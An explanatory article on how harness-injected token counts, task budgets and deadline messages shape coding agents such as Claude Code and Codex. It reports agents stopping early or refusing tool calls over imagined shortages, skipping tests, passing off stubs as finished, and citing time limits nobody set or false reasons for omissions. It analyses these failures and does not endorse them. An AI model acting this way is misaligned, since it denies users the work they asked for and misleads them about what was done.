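# How token-budget notices and deadline messages change the work of coding agents

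## What a coding agent is told besides the user's request

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands, so it can carry out a request such as "fix the failing tests" over many steps. The software that connects the model to its tools, called the harness, also supplies much of the text the model reads. Some of this text describes the working directory or the permissions in force. Some of it gives limits, such as how many tokens remain, how much the run may cost, or when it has to end. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which providers count a model's input and output.

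Developers and users have reported agents that stop before the work is finished, skip checks, or blame a thin result on a time limit nobody set, and they suspect that token-budget notices and deadline messages are the cause. Controlled experiments so far have found less dramatic effects. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what text reaches the model, and the evidence on that is fairly good. Anthropic and OpenAI document much of what they send, and the code of OpenAI's agent is public. These sources show what a vendor sends and what effect the vendor hopes it will have, but they don't measure how the model responds.

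### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs tools for the model. The harness first sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the earlier input and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

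Anthropic gives an example in its guide to building agents on Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. Claude first runs the test suite and gets three failures, then reads the source file and the test file. In the third step it edits the source file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in a sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The harness ran the model four times for this one-sentence request, each time on a longer input.

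(The word "turn" causes trouble in this literature. Anthropic's guide counts each pass through the loop as a turn, while Codex counts everything between the user's message and the agent's final answer as one. "Step" is the safer word for a single pass.)

Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, as Bolin explains, so a sentence the harness adds once stays in the model's input at every later step unless something removes it. The input also keeps growing towards the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can take into account at once.

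### Where added text enters

The system prompt, a block of instructions at the very start of the input, is the oldest channel. Claude Code's system prompt used to include the instruction "default to writing no comments", which Anthropic quotes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. A user who wondered why the agent's code had so few comments would not have found the reason in their own messages.

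According to Bolin, the Codex harness inserts several things before the user's first sentence, in this order: a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions from the developer's configuration file, project instructions gathered from several sources, and a short description of the working directory and the shell. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The project instructions and the description of the working directory and shell have the role "user", so a message with that role was not necessarily written by a person at that moment.

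The harness adds other text later in the run, usually at the end of the conversation, largely because this costs less. Providers reuse computation from an earlier request when the new request begins with exactly the same text, a technique called prompt caching. Editing a line near the top breaks the match for everything after it. To tell the model about a change, such as a new working directory or a lower token balance, a harness therefore does better to append a message than to edit an old one. These messages typically appear beside a user's message or just after a tool result.

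Developers can also place system messages in the middle of a conversation, a feature Anthropic launched with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* records that only Opus 4.8 accepted them at first. By late November, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* also listed Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families. The system message must follow a user message, and a message that delivers tool results counts as one, so the harness can insert a notice at every step of the loop. Anthropic suggests using these messages to tell the agent, among other things, about a session deadline or a remaining token budget that has fallen below a threshold.

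When a system message conflicts with ordinary user text, the system message takes precedence, because the model treats it as coming from the application's operator. Anthropic advises developers to state a fact ("the remaining token budget is now" some number) and let the model act on it, since Claude's training makes it resist system text that appears to work against the user. However, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can treat a system message directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it, a side effect of training against malicious instructions hidden in tool output. A budget notice placed there may therefore have full operator authority with one Claude model and very little with another.

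By default, a mid-conversation system message stays in the input permanently, so a harness that appends the remaining budget after every tool call also leaves all the outdated figures there. Anthropic has since added a beta option that hides a message from the model once the next user message or tool result arrives.

### Running counts of the context window

Some Claude models receive a token count that neither the user nor the developer asked for. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Context windows* gave the format for a model with a window of a million tokens. At the start, the model received a tag named `budget:token_budget` that contained the number 1000000. After each tool call it received a second tag, named `system_warning`, with text such as this:

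`Token usage: 35000/1000000; 965000 remaining`

In this example the conversation has used 35,000 of the window's 1,000,000 tokens, or 3.5%. The agent could repeat everything it has done so far 27 more times before running out of room. The tag name includes the word "warning" whether 3.5% or 95% of the window is gone. By late November the documentation's example used a 200,000-token window, and the same 35,000 tokens would be 17.5% of it.

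Anthropic's list of models that get these tags has changed several times. When Opus 4.6 was current, the list included only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The June list added Sonnet 4.6. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* also listed Sonnet 5, and excluded Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models of the time. The late November version lists only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has deprecated. It is unclear whether Anthropic switched the tags off for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 or corrected a mistake in the list. Either way, readers of a report about an agent reacting to its token counter need the model name and date to tell which counter, if any, the agent received.

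Anthropic's stated aim was the opposite of early stopping. In the June version, Anthropic wrote that it had trained these models to use the count to persist until the very end of a task, and compared a model without the count to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock. (Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, has described something closer to the reverse, models that cut work short when they believe the window is nearly full.)

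### Budgets that a developer sets

For newer models, Anthropic offers an explicit alternative called the task budget, in a beta whose identifier is dated 13 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens to cover all the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text in response to one user message. Anthropic's servers then insert a countdown into the conversation and update it as the model works.

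Anthropic gives an example in which Claude has a task budget of 100,000 tokens and is asked to audit code for security problems. Claude's initial thinking and first tool call use 5,000 tokens, leaving about 95,000. The tool result adds 2,800 tokens and Claude generates another 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave about 81,000. The harness resends the earlier conversation at each step, but the countdown includes each piece of text only once. The agent has used 19% of its task budget, while the same 19,000 tokens would fill about 2% of a million-token context window. A notice about the budget would therefore give a very different impression of how much room remains than a notice about the window.

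Anthropic presents the countdown as a way for the model to pace itself and finish gracefully, for instance with a summary of its findings, and notes that the model thinks less as the budget runs down. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it. The hard limit on output is a separate parameter, `max_tokens`, which cuts off a single response when it reaches a set length. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still counts earlier history that remains in the conversation against it. An agent that stopped because its budget ran out, and then receives the message "Continue", may therefore start with less than a full budget.

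Task budgets work on Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and on the Fable and Mythos models. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 don't support them. These three models are also missing from the late-November list for the automatic tags, so Anthropic's servers now send them neither kind of count. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets on any model, so people who use it at a terminal aren't seeing the effects of this feature, though the harness may add other information.

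In Anthropic's scheme, a task budget governs how much work the model does in total, while the effort setting governs how thoroughly it reasons at each step and so how many tokens it tends to use. The developer passes effort as a parameter. A mid-conversation system message can now change it too, but Anthropic notes that a message with no other content adds no text at its position in the conversation. A developer can therefore make a run cheaper without telling the model that tokens are scarce. Codex has a comparable setting, with levels from minimal to xhigh.

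One of the two ways OpenAI has built budgets into Codex is `/goal`, a feature that arrived in version 0.128.0 at the end of April 2026. It keeps the agent looping until it judges the goal complete or exhausts a token budget. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, traced the feature mainly to two prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for reaching the budget limit. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the continuing prompt gives the elapsed clock time, tokens used, total budget and tokens left. When the budget runs out, the harness injects the second prompt instead of ending the session immediately, and the agent writes a progress summary before it stops (Vaughan, 2026).

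The second is a "rollout budget" that several agents share while working on one job. OpenAI's *示例配置*, an annotated sample configuration for Codex, marks it as under development and off by default. When a developer turns it on, the harness sends a reminder each time the agents use another tenth of the limit, unless the developer chooses a different interval. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent developer's reading of the code changes, gives the wording: "You have weighted 42,000 tokens left in the shared session token budget."

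"Weighted" means that the harness can multiply input and output tokens by different factors before subtracting them from the budget. With OpenAI's default weights of 1.0, a step that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 subtracts 11,000. If the developer sets the input weight to 0.1, the same step subtracts 2,000. Because agents share the budget, the figure that one agent receives can drop sharply even when that agent has done almost nothing.

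### Four limits and a clock

Several different things can bring a run to an end, and a phrase like "running out of budget" can refer to any of them.

The size of the context window depends on both the model and the product. Anthropic gives its recent models a million tokens and its older ones 200,000. On paid chat plans, however, Opus 4.8 has 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. A model that reaches the limit while writing stops mid-response. Many harnesses can keep a task going after the window fills by using compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Codex compacts automatically past a threshold, and Claude Code does so as the window fills. The summary loses detail and may omit instructions from early in the session. A usage line like the one above shows how many tokens remain in the window, but not whether compaction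 will free more space. The two models that still receive the line are too old for Anthropic's server-side compaction, so they rely on the harness to compact.

A spending cap limits money, or tokens as a stand-in for money. In Anthropic's agent kit, the developer sets it in dollars with `max_budget_usd`. The harness can count the cost of a response only after it arrives, so Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever other agents in the run spend before they stop. Compaction doesn't reduce the amount already spent.

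A step limit caps the number of passes through the loop, however long each one is. In the example with the failing tests, a limit of two would have ended the run before Claude edited anything or sent the user a closing message.

A clock deadline is a point in time by which the agent must finish its task. Coding agents also encounter many time limits that aren't deadlines for the task. The tool that Codex uses to run commands takes a timeout in milliseconds, and OpenAI shows a default of 60 seconds for calls to certain external tools. These timeouts stop a single command or call that hangs, but they don't limit how long the agent may work.

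None of the token figures above can serve as a deadline. Converting tokens to minutes requires knowing the model's speed, which varies even for a single model: claudekit's summary of the Opus 4.8 release lists a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. If the normal speed were 50 tokens per second, 100,000 output tokens would take about 33 minutes, or as little as 13 in fast mode. Tool calls make the conversion less reliable still, because a test suite can run for an hour and return a few dozen tokens, while opening a large file takes an instant and can use thousands. Even a perfect conversion would give only a duration. A deadline exists only if somebody wants the work by a certain time, and a token count doesn't include that information. Anthropic's comparison with a clock on a cooking show is therefore unfortunate, since that clock counts down to a deadline.

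Codex tracks tokens and time separately. The record that the harness keeps for each goal, reprinted in 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, has fields for the token budget, tokens used and seconds elapsed, but none for a time limit. An agent working under `/goal` is therefore told how long it has been working but not given a deadline. In June 2026 OpenAI also added reminders based on the current time, which Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026) lists separately from the rollout budget. If an agent's context contains only a token count, nothing in it supports a claim that time is short.

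### Telling an agent about a limit and enforcing it

Disclosure means giving the agent text about a limit. Enforcement means that software ends or blocks a run that reaches the limit. A developer can use either without the other.

| | Software enforces the limit | Nothing enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The model receives a notice** | Codex's rollout budget; the context window on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's task budgets; a deadline that exists only as a sentence in the prompt |
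| **The model receives no notice** | Step and dollar caps in Anthropic's agent kit, as documented; the context window on newer Claude models, unless the harness adds a count | A cost target that the developer merely watches on a dashboard |

Some cases fit less neatly. The `/goal` budget in Codex lies between the two upper cells, since the harness tells the agent to wrap up but doesn't cut it off. The dollar cap in Anthropic's kit can show up in the conversation once spending reaches it, because an attempt to start a helper agent then fails with the text "Budget limit reached". Codex's rollout budget is strict but doesn't stop agents immediately. As Vaughan describes it, agents that are already generating a response may finish it, and the harness then aborts each of them at its next accounting point.

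This distinction helps explain why a task was left unfinished. A limit the agent never learns of can cut a run short, but it can't make the agent skip a test an hour earlier. An advisory budget can affect only the agent's choices, because it acts only through what the model reads. When a limit is both announced and enforced, as the rollout budget is, unfinished work might result from the cutoff or from the agent's earlier choices. The final code won't show which, but the harness's records often will. Anthropic's kit returns different error codes for the step cap and the dollar cap. Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, distinguishes among runs that hit the step limit, used up their total tokens, used up their output tokens, or ended with a truncated response. If the log shows none of these and the model stopped calling tools, the model chose to stop.

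## Agents that stop early because they think they are running out of room

An agent sometimes has a good reason to stop before its work is done. Suppose an agent is moving a codebase to a new library and needs about 30,000 more tokens to finish, in a harness without compaction. If the context window has 10,000 tokens left, the shortage is real, and the best thing the agent can produce is a clear note on what remains. If the window has 120,000 tokens left, stopping with the same note is an early stop, because the agent could still finish. The agent may have misjudged 120,000 tokens as too few. Or a notice in its input may have given the balance as 5,000, or given a correct balance for a limit that doesn't apply to the task. In either of those cases the notice was misleading, and the agent may have reasoned soundly from it.

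Whatever the cause, the user gets much the same message, such as "I've finished the first half, and here is a summary for the next session". But the remedy depends on the cause. A bigger context window won't help an agent that misjudges how much room it has, and a better model may still stop early if it is given a wrong token count. Most reports of early stopping leave out how much room the agent actually had, which makes the cause hard to identify.

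### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached what it took to be the limit, it began summarizing its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly to finish tasks. Cognition also found that it took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, "even when it had plenty of room left".

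The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its estimates were very precise. A user who reads an exact figure would naturally assume that the agent had looked it up, so the precision makes the error harder to notice.

Other habits changed with how much room the model seemed to think it had. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to files near the end of its window, and it spent more tokens on summaries when the window was shorter. It sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself. Early in a session, it ran many tool calls in parallel, which fills the window faster, and it became more cautious later.

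Cognition doesn't report how often this happened or how much room was left when sessions ended early. The rebuilt Devin scored 12% higher on Cognition's end-to-end evaluations, so the new model was an improvement overall despite this behavior. The shortcuts went away when Cognition gave the model a million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, which increased the apparent room without changing the usable room.

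Anthropic trained such models to use their token count so that they would persist with tasks, but its own engineers later reported the behavior that Cognition had seen. In an engineering post of March 2026, they described Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up work prematurely as it approached what it believed was its limit. Compaction alone didn't fix the problem, so the engineers cleared the window entirely and handed the task to a fresh agent with written notes. Compaction is supposed to free a large part of the window, so a model that still hurries afterwards is probably not responding to a real shortage.

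The same post credits the next model, Opus 4.5, with largely removing the behavior. The post's author dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* likewise uses the resets as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can go stale as models improve. However, Opus 4.5 was missing from Anthropic's list of models that receive the automatic token count, at least by the time Opus 4.6 was current. If it never received the count, switching to it also removed the counter, and either change could explain the improvement.

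It is also odd that a model with an exact count in its input would keep underestimating how many tokens it had left. Perhaps Devin's requests didn't include the count, or the model didn't rely on it. Cognition doesn't mention the tags.

### Countdowns and ordinary early stops in the Fable models

*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's most direct statement about budget notices, reports that in very long sessions this later model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize the task and hand it over, or cuts back the work it was asked to do. According to Anthropic, the most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where they can or to add a reassurance. Fable 5 doesn't receive the automatic tags that Sonnet 4.5 did, so a countdown of the context window would have to come from the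 harness.

Anthropic is well placed to observe this, since it can see how the model behaves in many harnesses. But "most often" describes the cases where the model showed concern, and a developer needs to know how often a countdown produces concern. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 very long sessions include an offer to hand off, and that 8 of those 10 had a countdown. If 800 of the 1,000 sessions had a countdown, the rate of offers is 1% with or without one, so the countdown made no difference. If only 100 sessions had one, the rate is 8% with a countdown and about 0.2% without. Anthropic's word "triggered" suggests that it saw something like the second pattern, but it published no figures.

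The same guide separately covers early stops unrelated to a budget. Deep into a long session, Fable 5 can end its turn by announcing a step ("I'll now run X") without making the tool call. It can also stop to ask for permission it doesn't need. A short reply such as "continue" gets it to continue working.

These ordinary stops continue in the newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of Anthropic's guide to the next release, describes the same two habits and proposes a long passage of instructions against them. Anthropic reports that most of the benefit comes from the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching. This suggests that the model was stopping mainly to wait for a reply, rather than because it was running low on tokens. But the passage also includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long", so Anthropic hadn't ruled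 out length as a reason.

By November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* opened with a list of ten symptoms. Ending a turn before the work is done was near the top, and none of the ten concerned a token count. On long tasks with many steps, the model sometimes closes with a list of what remains, offers to continue, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort.

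The effort setting could therefore explain many of these complaints, even when the model's input contains no notice. A user who switches an agent from high to medium effort to save money may get more unfinished tasks, with final messages that look just like those of an agent short of tokens. If the harness also shows a token counter, the user may blame the counter instead of the effort setting.

Agents can still work for long stretches. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional customer story, Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls that he asked Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up, and it worked for eight hours. The story doesn't mention whether Devin, Cognition's coding agent, showed the model a countdown.

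### Two complaints about notices in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code have blamed two different notices for early stopping, one accurate and one allegedly false.

The running token count in the `system_warning` tag is accurate. *The Warning That Wasn't a Warning*, a user's essay from February 2026, criticizes the warnings for starting at the first tool call, with 19,000 of 200,000 tokens used, and then following every tool result. The essay describes Claude as reluctant to read files or make changes with 90% of the window free. It also cites GitHub issue 9239 about the warnings, which Anthropic closed as "not planned". Since the numbers were correct, the agent would have misjudged how much room it had left, possibly because of the word "warning". The essay is weak evidence of an effect, because it infers the agent's fear from its behavior and doesn't compare these sessions with ones that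 lacked the tag.

The other complaint dates from April 2026. Dustin's AI Lab's *What Anthropic Did This Time*, a blog post summarizing discussions on Reddit, relays reports that Claude had begun giving shorter answers, refusing tool calls and stopping mid-task with advice to start a new session because its token budget was low. According to the post, users who searched their session logs found this line in the system prompt:

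`<total_tokens>40000 tokens left</total_tokens>`

According to the post, the number is hardcoded and unrelated to the user's real usage. If that is right, the notice is misleading, and an agent that believed it at the start of a task would have reason to economize. Having 40,000 tokens left would mean that the session had used 80% of a 200,000-token window, or 96% of a million-token window.

This user report is unconfirmed. The blog's account is second-hand, and no known bug report or reply from Anthropic supports it. The post doesn't give a Claude Code version or the number of affected users. The tag's name also differs from the two that Anthropic documents for its automatic counts. Even if the line was real and never changed, the figure may not have been fabricated, as the blog claims it was. It could have been a fixed allowance for something smaller than the whole window, such as a single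 turn.

Anthropic's post-mortem describes other Claude Code problems from around that time. One was a bug, fixed on 10 April, that appeared only in stale sessions and took more than a week to trace. Another involved a system prompt change intended to make Claude less wordy, which could shorten answers regardless of how many tokens remained. Neither obviously explains why an agent would tell its user that the token budget was running low, so that detail is the best evidence for the blog's interpretation. Settling the matter would require the original logs, showing both the line and the true token usage.

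### Models from other developers

Two research groups have looked for similar behavior in models other than Anthropic's. Both report quantitative results, though neither study used mainly ordinary software maintenance tasks.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi in *Lost in Context*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. The models had to write out every move in a single answer, and the task prompt didn't mention a token limit. Other language models read the reasoning and flagged statements that the answer would be too long or impractical to write out. When a model made such a statement and gave up, the researchers attributed the failure to context anxiety.

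The first column of figures below gives the share of each model's failures classified this way. The next gives the number of tokens needed to write the 12-disk answer, calculated from the paper's estimates of about 25 tokens per move for Claude and 13 for the others.

| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Tokens needed for 12 disks | Output limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | about 102,000 | 64,000 |
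| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | about 53,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | about 53,000 | 60,000 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 19.7% | about 53,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | about 102,000 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | about 53,000 | 65,536 |

The behavior is not confined to Claude. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking show a lot of it, and Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term, is among the models that show it least. This result needn't contradict Cognition, since answering a puzzle in one reply has little in common with a long session full of tool calls.

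The last two columns conflict with Igbinedion and colleagues' claim that even the largest puzzles fit within every model's output limit. By their own estimates, the 12-disk answer is too long for either Claude model, so a Claude model that declined it for lack of room was right. On the same puzzle, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, if reasoning counts toward the same limit. The 10-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 26,000 tokens for Claude, so a complaint about lack of room there is much better evidence of misjudgment.

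For the same model and number of disks, the researchers found that accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a complaint. This is a correlation, and a model may be more likely to complain about a puzzle's length when it is already failing to solve it. The classification is also rough. In a check of 50 reasoning traces against human labels, the automated judges were wrong about a fifth of the time in each direction.

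In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints. On 7-disk puzzles, the complaint rate fell from 63% to 34%, and the model solved two of 30 instead of one. On 5-disk puzzles, the complaint rate fell from 28% to 12%, and the model solved 25 of 30 instead of 23. Most of the hard puzzles it had been giving up on were evidently ones it couldn't solve anyway.

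The other study, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), is closer to a working agent's situation because the models received live information about a limit that the harness enforced. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about government finance documents and on machine-learning competitions. The harness showed each model how full its context window was and warned it as it neared the limit. The models could free space by replacing part of their own history with a summary.

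With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the first warning and returned an answer, while the other three models mostly compacted their context and carried on. Across all limits, Opus used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. Opus was short of space when the warning appeared, but it often stopped when it could have used the tool to make more. Devoto and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were wrong or incomplete. At small limits, though, Opus scored lower than it did when the harness compacted automatically, which suggests that stopping early lowered its scores.

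These models also compacted when they didn't need to. Their normal instructions told them to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from about 84% of a 128,000-token window to 29%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% of a 256,000-token window to 40%. Opus 5.5 first compacted at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token window, with more than 100,000 tokens still free. GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive. Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety, which is a loose use of the term because an agent that compacts early keeps working. But it can lose information it needs. With limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness did the compacting. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

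### Telling a budget effect from ordinary early stopping

If a notice makes agents stop early, an agent that reads "20,000 remaining" should stop more often than one that reads "800,000 remaining" with the same task, history and effort setting, whatever the true balance is. Early stops with other causes should be about as common with either number or none. Neither the user complaints nor Anthropic's guides provide this comparison. Cognition's enlarged window comes closest, but Cognition gave no counts. The NVIDIA study varied the actual limit along with the displayed usage, so its results don't separate the two effects.

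Everyday logs are poor evidence of whether a low countdown makes a model stop early, because the countdown usually gets low only when the session is already long. Fable 5's ordinary early stops also tend to come late in long sessions, so a developer would find more unfinished work at low token balances even if the model ignored the countdown. Short sessions with small budgets, and long sessions that have just compacted and have plenty of room again, are more useful because they help separate the effect of the balance from the effect of session length.

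An agent's explanation for stopping is worth reading, but it doesn't prove why the agent stopped. If the agent blames the context limit when most of the window is free, it is wrong about how much room it has. That mistake may not have caused the stop, since a model that was going to stop anyway can still produce a plausible reason. A budget notice is easier to rule out as the cause when a Fable 5.2 agent at medium effort ends with a list of remaining work in a harness that shows no counter, because the agent never received a notice.

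## Shortcuts and the time limits agents cite for them

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and run the full test suite, and the agent finishes with the message "The bug is fixed. Given time constraints, I ran only the tests for the file I changed." The harness logs every command, so anyone can check which tests the agent ran, but the reason it gave is much harder to check. The agent's input may show that nobody set a time limit, which would make the reason false, but it won't show whether the agent would have run the full suite if it had believed it had enough time.

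Agents leave work out, and misreport it, even in ordinary sessions where nobody mentions a limit. When a user finds work missing and sees a limit mentioned in the agent's message or in the logs, the limit may have caused the omission, but complaints about budget notices usually assume that it did.

### Three tests for a shortcut

An agent takes a shortcut when it drops or fakes part of what the task requires to finish with less work. To judge a case, it helps to ask whether the agent dropped a requirement, whether the limit was real, and whether it disclosed the omission. The table applies these questions to four invented cases. In the two about skipped tests, the user asked for a passing test suite, and the suite's output takes up 8,000 tokens.

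| Case | Requirement dropped? | Limit real? | Omission disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the tests with 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens used | Yes | No | Depends on the final message |
| Agent skips the tests with 195,000 of 200,000 tokens used | Yes | Yes, unless the agent or harness can make room | Depends on the final message |
| Agent offers a smaller solution under an enforced spending cap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
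| Agent reports a stub as finished work | Yes | Makes no difference | No |

With 35,000 of a million tokens used, the agent has room to run the test suite 120 times, so skipping it is a shortcut whatever the agent writes afterwards. If the agent writes "I didn't run the tests", the user at least knows that the code is untested. If it adds "because of limited context", it also gives the user a false reason.

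An agent that has used 195,000 of its 200,000 tokens has no room for 8,000 tokens of test output. The shortage is real, but it may not justify skipping the tests, because a limit justifies skipping work only if no smaller version of the work fits within it. The agent could save the output to a file and read only the last few lines, which might take 200 tokens, or the harness might compact the conversation and free most of the window.

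As an example of the smaller solution, suppose a user asks an agent to move 40 endpoints of a web service to a new library with a $10 cap. The agent estimates that $10 will pay for 25 endpoints, moves those, leaves the other 15 working as before and lists them. The user gets less than they asked for, but they know it and can raise the cap. This isn't a shortcut, because the agent left work out to stay within the cap and not to save effort. The estimate is still worth checking, because if the 25 endpoints cost only $4, the cap wasn't what stopped the agent.

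A stub is a placeholder, such as a function that always returns the same value so that the program runs. Stubs are normal in unfinished code, but they become a problem when an agent reports one as finished. A token limit never excuses this, because "This function is still a stub" takes fewer than a dozen tokens, about as many as the false report.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the long testing report published with the model, describes a user who asked for a visual indicator of the selected language in dictation mode. Claude built it for the main chat screen but left out the Claude Code screen, on the grounds that Claude Code had no language picker. It disclosed the omission in its summary. When the user asked about it, Claude said its reasoning had been partly an assumption, made to keep the change within the ticket's scope. It then checked the code and found that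 dictation in Claude Code does use a language.

This case involved no limit, and the agent's disclosure let the user catch the gap, as it should. But the agent gave one reason for the gap while working and a somewhat different one when asked, and the first turned out to be false, so an agent can openly report what it left out and still give the wrong reason.

### Time limits that nobody set

An unsupported time claim is a statement that time is short when nothing in the agent's context sets a time limit. Checking for one means reading everything the model received, including the system prompt, tool results and any notes from earlier sessions. The exact wording also matters, because an agent working under Codex's `/goal` receives the elapsed time, which supports "I have been working for two hours" but not "I am nearly out of time". A user's "I need this by noon" sets a limit, but an agent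 without a clock would still be guessing if it wrote that noon was close.

Reports of agents citing time limits for shortcuts are mostly anecdotes, and the more detailed ones tend to be about tokens rather than time. For example, the Claude Code complaints that Dustin's AI Lab relayed in April 2026 were about a low token budget. To judge how serious the problem is, a developer would need the exact injected text, the agent's words, and how many sessions out of the total included such a claim. The April reports don't include that last number.

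System cards are a better source because they quote real sessions. The Opus 4.8 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each describe five failures from Anthropic's own daily use of the models. The agents skipped checks, lost track of instructions and reported work they hadn't done. The quoted agent doesn't blame a shortage of time or tokens in any of the ten examples. This shows that agents cut corners without that excuse, but ten examples selected by Anthropic aren't enough to tell how rare the excuse is.

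Pilot users of Opus 4.8 told Anthropic that the model hesitated too much and stopped early, often to ask unnecessary questions, and that it sometimes told them to go to bed. The bedtime advice is the closest thing in the model's card to an unsupported time claim. Anthropic calls it "a strange recurring issue" but doesn't say how often it happened or whether the model could see the time of day. If the model couldn't, it assumed a late hour that nothing in the context supported.

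### From "few tokens left" to "little time left"

A budget notice can be explicit about tokens without mentioning minutes. Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance company Ramp, injected a live token counter into a coding agent's prompt. In one example, the agent had used 11,431 of its 50,000 budgeted tokens, and the notice showed "38,569 remaining" with a warning that reasoning also counted toward the budget.

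A model that concludes "time is short" from such a notice is making an inference. The inference is easy to make because "budget", "remaining", "running low" and "nearly out" apply equally well to money, tokens and hours. For human developers, money and time also tend to run out together, because most of the cost of their work is their time. A person who writes that a project has used up its budget usually means that there is no time left to work on it, and models learn from a great deal of text by such people.

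Agents are also poor judges of how long they have been working. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* found that the error in agents' estimates of how long a task had taken doubled when the researchers removed timestamps from the transcript. The estimates did rise with the length of the transcript, and the agents could rank tasks by duration.

Transcript length is a poor measure of elapsed time, since an hour-long build may add less text than opening a single file. A token counter measures nearly the same thing, so it could reinforce the mistake of judging time by transcript length. When few tokens remain, the transcript is also long, and an agent could take both as signs that a lot of time has passed.

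Overestimating elapsed time doesn't fully explain why agents say they have run out of time. An agent that thinks it has worked for six hours when it has worked for one would conclude that it has run out of time only if it also assumed a time limit. That assumption could plausibly come from a budget notice, which does contain a limit, but an error in estimating elapsed time isn't evidence that it came from there.

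Deciding when to stop also requires judging the quality of the work so far, and agents aren't good at that either. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that when models scored their own work on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 seemed to guess much the same score whatever the true one was. Opus 5 rated itself 11 to 15 points too low, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7 points too high. An agent that overrates its work may stop because it judges the result good enough. If its final message mentions the token budget, a user could easily blame the budget when the agent had actually misjudged its work.

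### Whether the stated reason is the cause

An agent that reports skipping tests for lack of time, when nobody had set a time limit, may simply have mistaken a token count for a deadline and cut the work to fit.

The agent may instead have repeated a stock phrase. Human developers write "due to time constraints" in commit messages, code comments and status reports when something is missing. A model that learned from this text might add the phrase wherever its own work has a gap, even if no time limit affected the work. Telling users to go to bed looks like a similar habit, since people say this to each other late in a long working session.

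Or the agent may have been going to skip the tests anyway, and then justified it with whatever was at hand, such as a budget notice.
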